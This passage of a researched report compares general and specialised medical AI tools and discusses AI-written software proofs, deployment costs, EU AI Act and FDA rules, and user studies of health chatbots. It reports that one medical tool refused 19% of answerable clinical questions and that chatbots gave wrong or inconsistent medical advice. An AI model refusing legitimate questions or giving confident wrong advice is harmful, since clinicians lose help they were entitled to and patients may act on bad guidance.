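A buyer might accept these costs if specialised products were safer. Doctors can already choose between general chatbots and medical ones such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two widely used tools built on language models that answer clinicians' questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared these two tools with three general models. On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models and an additional test.

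The revised study has three parts:

- 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing examination;
- 500 requests from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of whether a model responds as expert clinicians would want;
- 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked an in-house version of GPT during their work.

In the third part, 12 US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above its search results. The scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and from the journal's *Peer Review File* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026), which contains the reviewers' reports and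 the researchers' replies.

| System | MedQA, correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real questions, average rating out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models did better than the medical tools in all three parts, but not always by much. On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, which could easily be due to chance. The gap on HealthBench was much larger. On the real questions, all 12 physicians rated the general models above the medical tools overall, and the medical tools did about as well as Google's free summaries.

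#### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer thought the first version had fundamental flaws. OpenAI had made HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model scored highest. The general models might also have seen the public test questions during training. No physician had judged any of the answers.

In response, the researchers added the real questions, which had never been public, so no model could have learned them beforehand. For HealthBench, they replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The grading no longer depended on one company, but the three graders were also the three general models being tested. The reviewer said the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence, and the researchers agreed.

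Another objection was that Vishwanath and colleagues had used the medical tools through a web browser and the general models through a direct programming connection. The browser versions may have had hidden instructions or length limits. The researchers replied that the medical tools offered no other access. They declined to make all the answers the same length, because length and layout affect how useful an answer is to a doctor.

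The timing also favoured the general models on the two public tests. The researchers used general models from February 2026 but had collected the medical tools' answers the previous autumn. They put the real clinical questions to the medical tools in February, so the physicians' ratings don't have this problem.

Those ratings have other weaknesses. The physicians agreed fairly well on the overall ranking but much less on single answers. Their agreement on single answers was between 0.10 and 0.20, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although most disagreements were by one point. The questions also came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general chatbot, so they may be the kind of questions that such a chatbot handles well. OpenEvidence's lowest average rating was 2.84, for clarity, which the researchers took as a sign that its weakness was communication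 rather than knowledge.

#### The dispute after publication

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence then asked the journal to retract the paper and apologise. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused the researchers a connection to its system that they wanted for an in-house product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required.

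UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study. The researchers had published their scoring rules and some of the questions, but not all 100. Releasing the full set would let outsiders check the work, though developers could then train future models on it.

A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models. None of its authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. The first study's reviewers had also cited NOHARM, a separate safety test on which a medical model narrowly beat the best general model. The ranking may therefore depend on the questions, the judges and the month of the test.

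#### Good answers and safe use

Physicians also marked answers they considered harmful or invented. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave either kind, but 100 questions are too few to find rare harms. By the rule of three, even a system with no harmful answers in 100 could have a true rate of up to 3%, which would mean up to 30 harmful answers a day at a hospital whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day.

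A larger test would take a lot of physicians' time. Evaluating six systems on 100 questions took 1,800 ratings, three per answer, which is 150 hours of work if each rating takes five minutes. Testing one system on 3,000 questions would take 750 hours. If none of the answers were harmful, that would be enough to rule out a rate of harmful answers above 1 in 1,000, but the hospital might have to repeat the test when the developer replaced the model.

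UpToDate refused 19% of the real questions, while the three general models and OpenEvidence refused between 1% and 3%. A refusal may be the right response when a question lies outside a tool's intended use. But if the tool refuses a question it could have answered well, the doctor has to look elsewhere. The study found too few harmful answers in total to show whether UpToDate's refusals prevented any harm.

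Vishwanath and colleagues also categorized the physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers. Physicians noted omissions of safety-critical information 12 times for OpenEvidence, 8 times for Google, 3 times for UpToDate and between 2 and 4 times for each general model. Comments were optional, and the researchers chose the categories after reading them, so these counts are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that the two medical tools fail in different ways, even though their average ratings are close.

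None of this measures what happens to patients. A doctor who can quickly check a source may catch a wrong dose, so a tool that makes more mistakes but gives good references could be safer in use. Spichak quotes a pediatrician, Joel Selanikio, who prefers OpenEvidence partly for its references and layout. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, thinks physicians naturally favour the more fluent general models, and there is too little evidence, in her view, to say whether any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

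The study is decent evidence that the medical label on these two products did not mean better answers in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about narrow systems in general, because a tool that answers questions on all of medicine is not very narrow. LumineticsCore does one task with one camera, so its maker could test nearly all of its intended use in a single study. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI can be asked almost as many medical questions as a general chatbot, so specialising has not made them much easier to test.

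Price is also a poor guide. In February 2026, UpToDate's tool cost about $699 a year, while OpenEvidence was free to verified US clinicians and carried advertisements. GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million output tokens, so $699 would have paid for about 50,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, before charges for input, searches and hidden reasoning. A hospital would also have to pay for its own testing, whichever tool it chose. According to TechTarget, the makers of the medical tools don't disclose how they built them, which leaves buyers to judge their safety without independent evidence.

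### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

For some software, a mathematical proof can replace testing. In formal verification, someone writes down exactly what a program must or must not do, then proves that it complies for every allowed input. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step. The rule of three doesn't apply because the proof doesn't rely on a sample of inputs.

Proving software correct used to be too expensive for most programs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, whose proofs are eight times as long as the program. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to lower the cost. He argued that a language model can make mistakes while writing a proof without endangering anyone, because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again.

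The change came within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs share. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took only a few weeks.

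The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned what these tests look for into statements about all inputs, then proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, not every way of using the libraries;
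- each input must be smaller than 64 megabytes;
- each program does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory;
- the program runs on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

Within those conditions, the programs cannot crash or misuse memory. However, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own statement that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard library, glibc. The proofs do not automatically apply in that setting.

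Leip's team at the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and published a first proof at the end of October. It covers a complete run of one program, and it too holds only if the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, Linux grants certain requests for memory, and nothing outside the program interferes with it. The proof does not rule out a crash while the program is starting up.

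The project provides a measured example of how breadth can add complexity. To run fast on many kinds of processor, glibc chooses among optimised versions of the same routine. The version it uses to compare two pieces of text on the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in the simpler library that Anthropic used has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Both do the same job, but a prover has far more to check in the glibc version.

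Other proofs cover more common hardware. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI to verify key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal on 64-bit ARM processors. The AI wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, and a mistake in them could make a valid proof irrelevant. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) therefore think that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and what to assume. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells such work.

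A proof that applies to only one setting still has an advantage over a clean test record, because whoever writes it must state its conditions. Anyone proving that Ariane 4's horizontal bias could not overflow would have had to write down the rocket's maximum horizontal speed as an assumption. Ariane 5's engineers could then have compared that number with the speeds on their own trajectory.

These methods do not yet extend to large neural networks. The National Academies report notes that nobody knows how to specify mathematically that an image contains a car, so engineers have to test the part of the system that recognises cars. A hospital might soon be able to buy alarm software proven never to crash, but it would still need patients' records to find out how often the alarms are right.

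### Comparing three strategies

A developer serving several settings can build one universal system, many narrow ones, or a general base that is tuned and limited locally. The ECG software in the four-hospital study is close to a universal system, since one locked version with one threshold worked about equally well at all four. LumineticsCore is a narrow system. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a general base that each hospital retrains and gives its own threshold.

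The cheapest choice depends largely on the number of settings. The costs below are invented, and the comparison holds only if all three strategies reach the same level of safety. The universal system costs $30 million to build and test, plus $1.2 million per setting, including $1 million in value lost to excess caution. Each narrow system costs $5 million. The general base costs $15 million, plus $1.5 million per setting for tuning, limits and local tests.

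| Number of settings | One universal system | Separate narrow systems | General base with local tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $32.4 million | $10 million | $18 million |
| 10 | $42 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| 100 | $150 million | $500 million | $165 million |

With these figures, narrow systems are cheapest for up to 4 settings, the tuned base for 5 to 49, and the universal system for more than 50. If excess caution cost $2 million per setting instead of $1 million, the universal system would never be cheapest.

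A universal system therefore makes most sense when there are many similar settings and the same degree of caution suits them all, as seems true of the ECG software. Narrow systems suit a few valuable uses with very different dangers, especially when the intended use is small enough to test cheaply. The tuned base suits settings that share most of the task but differ in ways that local data can reveal, such as how common sepsis is at each hospital.

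The cost of testing depends as much on the required level of safety as on the number of settings. If checking one case costs $100, ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 costs $300,000, even if the test finds no errors. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 costs $30 million. Repeating the first test in 20 settings might be affordable, but repeating the second would cost $600 million. Strict targets therefore push developers to share evidence between settings or to find safety properties they can prove. Sharing evidence is safe only if the settings are alike in the ways that matter, and wrongly assuming they are does the most damage where the target is strictest.

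A tuned base also needs fewer test cases than separate systems, but the evidence for each site is weaker. If 20 hospitals pool 3,000 cases to test the base and each then checks 300 of its own, they need 9,000 cases in total, instead of the 60,000 needed for each to test 3,000. But 300 cases without an error can only rule out a local error rate above 1%, ten times the target. The hospitals have to rely on an argument that tuning and local conditions haven't made the base much worse, and the differences between the retrained sepsis models show that this can't be taken for granted.

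Operators can also combine products. TechTarget reports that Vishwanath and colleagues suggest hospitals build models from their own data and use general ones for less sensitive tasks. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in the study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for difficult cases. His approach costs almost nothing to set up, but it depends on each doctor knowing what each tool is good at.

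Maintenance can change how the three options rank on cost. A developer has to correct a fault in a universal system only once, but until then the fault may affect every setting. A fault in a narrow system may affect only one setting, but each system needs its own maintenance. Every update to a tuned base can change how the local version behaves. Four updates a year at 20 hospitals would mean 80 local checks, and a hospital can safely skip one only if the developer has told it exactly what changed.

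## What operators and users are told, and what they believe

To decide which local tests to run, an operator must know what a system is for, how the developer tested it and where it tends to fail. The EU's AI Act will require developers to disclose much of this for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, and systems that are part of products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

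### What the instructions must contain

The European Commission's *Article 13*, the Act's rule on instructions for use, requires developers to give operators information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". It must include at least:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy an operator can expect, how the developer measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it;
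- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people and what input data it needs;
- the measures that allow people to oversee it;
- the hardware and maintenance it needs, and any changes to it that the developer planned in advance.

It would be hard to call a warning complete if it were as vague as the one sent to Patriot crews in 1991, which did not say how many hours the system could run safely. The Ariane inquiry board asked for similar limits to be stated.

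A single accuracy figure can mislead even when it is correct. The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied between health systems, so a hospital would learn more from the range. It would also learn more from a note that the model may be worse at finding sepsis that begins during a hospital stay. Article 13 covers such a weakness if the developer knows of it or could foresee it. A developer that has tested its product at only one hospital may have little to report.

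The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, covers promotional and sales materials as well as instructions and technical documents. A company would therefore find it harder to limit its product to a narrow use in the manual while advertising it for a wider one.

### What operators must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators of high-risk systems to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If operators control the input data, they must ensure that they are relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities,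 and stop using it.

These duties address unfamiliar inputs and missing human safeguards, two of the ways a change of setting can cause harm. A clinic that bought a detector but had no nurse competent to check its results could be in breach if the instructions called for such a check. But Article 26 does not expressly require a local test, such as the silent trials at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, before first use. It also ties monitoring to the developer's instructions, so an operator with poor instructions may not know what to look for.

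### When the purpose changes

The European Commission's *Article 25* determines who is responsible for an adapted system. Suppose a bank buys a general chatbot for drafting letters and uses it to decide who gets a loan. The new purpose makes the chatbot a high-risk system, which it wasn't before, so the bank counts as its provider and takes on the developer's legal duties. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

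The bank did not train the model, so it could hardly meet those duties without help. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the European think tank CERRE, argued that the law needed to clarify how much help the original developer owes. Amendments adopted in July list three kinds of help, where relevant: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

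However, a developer can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That may be fair to a small company that never wanted its letter-writing program to judge loan applicants. But a developer can also release a very general system, add one sentence to its terms, and owe little help to a bank that ignores it. The bank would still have the developer's duties. Article 25 also requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, so the bank might get information that way, but it would have to negotiate an agreement.

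A change of purpose is also a narrower trigger than a change of setting. If a hospital in Lyon starts using a sepsis model that a hospital in Paris already uses, the purpose is the same, even if sepsis is twice as common in Lyon. Whether a new use counts as a change of purpose depends partly on how the developer has worded the purpose. A departure is much easier to recognise when the statement names the camera and excludes pregnant patients, as LumineticsCore's does, than when it says only "for detecting eye disease".

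### Which duties apply now

None of the duties in Articles 13, 25 and 26 applied as of December 5, 2026. They were due to start in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules already in force include bans on certain practices, duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI.

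The July amendments weakened this last duty. Developers and operators previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, considering the context in which staff will use the system, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer may therefore be able to comply by offering a suitable course, even if staff cannot name the system's limits afterwards. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

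Older systems get a further exemption. If a developer sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it may keep selling the same design to new employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly, but not if the program merely moves from an office to a shipyard, even though that may change the risk considerably. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

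The amendments also move machinery largely out of the AI Act. A robot that could work in a factory or a care home would probably count as machinery. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements on AI to the separate machinery law. These must reflect the Act's rules on the design of high-risk systems, including the instructions for use, but the list of rules to carry over does not include Article 26. The legal duties of a care home that buys such a robot will therefore depend on other legislation.

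### Intended use in American device law

In the United States, a medical device's intended use also affects how much evidence its maker must produce. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of 903 AI devices (97%) reached the market through a route called 510(k). Under this route, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, with similar technology and indications (the conditions and patients a device is for). This does not always require a clinical study. A device with no suitable predecessor must go through a stricter process.

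Comparing a new product with an older one makes sense when the two differ only slightly. But the older product may have entered the market by comparison with a third, and perhaps nobody has tested any of them on patients like those at a particular hospital. FDA rules even allow a maker to use a voluntarily recalled device as the predecessor. Ariane 5's engineers relied on a similar comparison with an older product for their guidance units.

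### What the public record shows about medical devices

A hospital choosing an AI device can read the summary the FDA publishes. Windecker and colleagues collected these summaries for every AI device on the agency's list up to August 31, 2024, and recorded whether each one reported a clinical performance study. The summaries for 505 devices (55.9%) reported one. Those for 218 (24.1%) stated that there had been no such study, and those for the other 180 (19.9%) did not mention whether there had been one.

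A hospital could learn little about its own setting from many of the reported studies. The documents omitted the study's design for 259 of the 505 devices. They gave results by sex for 145 and by age for 117. They gave specificity for only 176, and a hospital needs that figure to calculate what share of the alarms would be correct among its own patients.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for stronger evidence on all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They searched the agency's pages for links to a public register of clinical trials, and also searched a database of medical papers. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that directly matters to patients, such as survival, a stroke, a readmission to hospital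 or quality of life.

The two audits counted different things, so these numbers do not mean that clinical testing collapsed between them. Windecker and colleagues counted any clinical performance study mentioned in the documents, including studies of old records. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted registered trials they could link to a device, then applied a strict test to the main outcome. Even a well-run study of how accurately a program detects retinopathy would meet the first definition but would not count as a test of patient outcomes under the second.

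The figure of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not open every FDA summary and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Companies may also have unpublished results. The FDA can see material that the public cannot, and its reviewers may have had good reasons to authorise a device whose summary contains almost no information. The audit also did not include ordinary medical devices, so it cannot show whether AI products have less evidence behind them than products such as new infusion pumps.

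Even so, a buyer has to decide using the information it can get. A device with little public information about it might be safe in a rural clinic, but the clinic would have to test the device itself or ask the maker for more information to find out.

The trials also left out some groups. Among the 12 cardiovascular trials, 42% excluded pregnant women, and trials in several fields excluded people who did not speak English. Excluding a group can be reasonable, especially if the exclusion is on the label and clinicians follow it. It becomes dangerous when staff use the device on an excluded patient in an emergency without knowing that it wasn't tested on such patients.

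### Whether undisclosed testing predicts recalls

If devices without reported studies were more dangerous, one might expect makers to recall them more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

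Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), adjusted for year of clearance, medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall of devices from other companies.

Lee and colleagues reached the total of 182 by counting each pairing of a recall number and a device, so one fault that affected five models could count five times. Their odds ratio avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a device had any recall.

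Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked the link again using the 903 devices from the audit by Windecker and colleagues. Their simple count also shows more recalls where the public record lacks a study:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Reported as not done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
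| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The link between having a study and being recalled became much less certain after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware and had no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The plausible ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, largely overlap.

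Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with a physical machine, but 2.1% of software-only devices. If devices with hardware were also less likely to have a reported clinical study, the link between missing studies and recalls would look stronger than it is. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but Lee and colleagues did not.

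A recall is an imperfect sign of danger. A maker that watches its products closely may recall more of them than a careless rival. Lee and colleagues could not count software corrections that companies had not labelled as recalls. A device that performs badly for one group of patients may never be recalled, because no single hospital sees enough of those patients to notice.

Ren and colleagues also examined what had gone wrong, using reports to the FDA and safety notices from 18 European countries. Usage problems were the most common kind, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. These included cases where people did not use the software as the manufacturer expected. The reports do not establish whether the instructions were unclear, unread or deliberately ignored.

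### People who ask chatbots about their health

General chatbots are a harder case because many people use them for medical purposes that their makers have not validated. ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranked this misuse first among its health technology hazards for 2026. Its announcement, *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, notes that clinicians and patients increasingly use these products, although they are not regulated as medical devices.

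In electrosurgery, a surgeon cuts tissue with an electric current, and a pad on the patient's skin carries the current away. In one of its tests, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place the pad over the shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said they could. Following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns. An experienced theatre nurse might have caught the mistake, but a person who didn't already know the answer might not have.

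ECRI put AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Its specialists review incident investigations, databases of reported problems and their own product tests, then choose the hazards they consider most urgent. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that these are not necessarily the hazards known to cause the most frequent or severe incidents. First place therefore does not mean that chatbots hurt more patients than any other technology. Such a ranking can draw attention to a danger before many people have been harmed, but it depends on the specialists' judgement.

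ECRI tested general products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It deliberately left out ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, which are meant for health questions, so its findings cannot show that those are safer. In a comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues, physicians rated three general models above OpenEvidence. Those three models also refused a few of the clinicians' questions, so ECRI's announcement goes too far when it describes chatbots as programmed always to provide an answer.

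According to an OpenAI analysis cited by ECRI, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. If each of them asked one question and one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, ChatGPT would give more than 4,000 dangerous answers a day. But we can't tell from OpenAI's figure how many people ask about a serious symptom, how many answers are wrong, or how many people act on them. Some of those people might otherwise have found worse advice or none at all.

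ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, believes that people begin to rely on something without question when it "seems helpful and definitive", which would be poorly calibrated trust. His view is informed by ECRI's work, but neither the electrode test nor the 40 million figure measures how much people trust the answers. ECRI advises users to learn the tools' limitations and to check the answers with a knowledgeable source. Checking is easier for a nurse with colleagues nearby than for a patient who asked a chatbot because the local clinic had closed.

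The AI Act's duties on operators would do little to protect that patient. A hospital that uses a high-risk system has to provide competent oversight, but no such organisation oversees a chatbot that someone uses at home. That person's protection depends mostly on the developer's warnings and safeguards.

### Finding out what users believe

A survey can measure beliefs more directly than a list of hazards can, but the result depends heavily on the question. If drivers who use partial automation such as Tesla's Autopilot were asked whether they must supervise the car, nearly all might say yes, because they have seen the warning many times. A driver who got that right could easily get a second question wrong: "If a truck crossed the road ahead, would the car brake for it?" That question would test whether drivers know the limit that mattered at Delray Beach.

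The results also depend on which drivers are surveyed. People who have never used the feature may have got their ideas from advertisements, while regular users may have concluded from months of uneventful driving that the car copes with almost everything. A random sample of 600 regular users would measure the share who misjudge a limit to within about 4 percentage points. A larger sample would not remove the bias from recruiting volunteers through an owners' club. The answers can also go out of date when a software update changes what the car can do.

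What people believe about a system does not always determine how they use it. One driver may know that Autopilot does not reliably detect crossing traffic and look at a phone anyway, while another may wrongly think that it does but watch the road out of habit. People also tend to under-report conduct they know to be dangerous. Documents are even weaker evidence of behaviour than beliefs are, because they establish what a user could have known, not whether anyone read them. Experiments are needed to test whether better information makes people use a system more safely.

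Logs can fill part of the gap. Article 26 will require operators to keep any automatically generated logs of a high-risk system that they control for at least six months. If the logs included patients' ages and diagnoses, a hospital could count how often staff had used a program on patients its label excludes. It could then ask those staff what they thought the label allowed, to find out which of them had known about the limit.

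## Experiments on users: does knowledge of limits lead to safer use

If a hospital's logs show that staff often use a program on patients its label excludes, the hospital could train the staff or ask the developer to make the program reject such patients. Researchers can compare measures like these in experiments by randomly assigning people to different tools, warnings or training and recording what they do. Random assignment should make the groups similar in other ways, so a large difference in their results probably comes from what the researchers changed.

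### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they thought might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

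Three groups had to use a chatbot, each based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home except a language model, and most relied on an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

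When tested alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so in a little under half of its responses. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. They were right about 43% of the time overall, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, with or without a chatbot.

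### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see whether the chatbot had ever mentioned a relevant condition:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in a chat with a participant | Chose the right course of action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

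Out of 100 cases, the models alone would have named a relevant condition in about 95. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in about 69, and participants included one in at most 34 final answers. Some of this drop occurred because the model did not receive all the relevant details, but more of it occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. A participant who describes a headache but doesn't say that it came on within seconds has left out an important clue, and the chatbot may not ask how it started.

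Participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another participant got part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though all the participants lived in Britain. Anyone who noticed such errors would have had good reason to ignore the rest of the advice. Other participants judged the chatbot by how it sounded, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

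### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical models on exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the matching scenario right.

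An exam question comes with the relevant symptoms already picked out and a short list of possible answers. It doesn't test whether the model can find out what a patient forgot to mention, or whether anyone can understand the model's answer and act on it. Participants lost most of the information at those steps.

Some developers use a second language model to play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Real people differ much more in what they notice, how they describe it and whether they take advice.

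Moving a chatbot from an exam to a conversation with a worried person is therefore a change of setting, even if both require the same medical knowledge.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Participants took part from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three models tested. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do any better.

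A larger trial in China used somewhat newer models, DeepSeek v3 and r1. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it aimed to enrol 6,360 adults and finished in July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, gave a diagnosis and a level of urgency without help, then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Unlike the British experiment, this design can show whether each person improved. The entry gives no results.

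*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes apparent failures of consumer health chatbots largely to the format of the tests. This is a useful warning about benchmarks, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show whether patients now benefit more from using these chatbots.

The best evidence on a recent model comes from a randomised study of 101 American physicians, reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). Each physician wrote treatment plans for six real cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tool they liked. The researchers scored each plan on whether it included the actions the patient needed and avoided inappropriate ones, and gave more weight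 to more serious errors.

Physicians did modestly better with access to AI, but they still scored below the best models working alone. They often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had given them. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included these, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' own plans and the model's. When physicians used the chatbot, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it.

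Medical students have gained more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a case of a rare blood vessel inflammation, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

People with medical training therefore seem to benefit from language models, although some good advice still goes unused. They probably know which details to include and can recognise a sensible answer. It is still unclear whether the gap has narrowed for the general public.

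### A task beyond the tool's abilities

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group on realistic business tasks. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. The experiment also included a task designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, in which the right recommendation depended on combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 got it right, compared with about 70% of those who had it.

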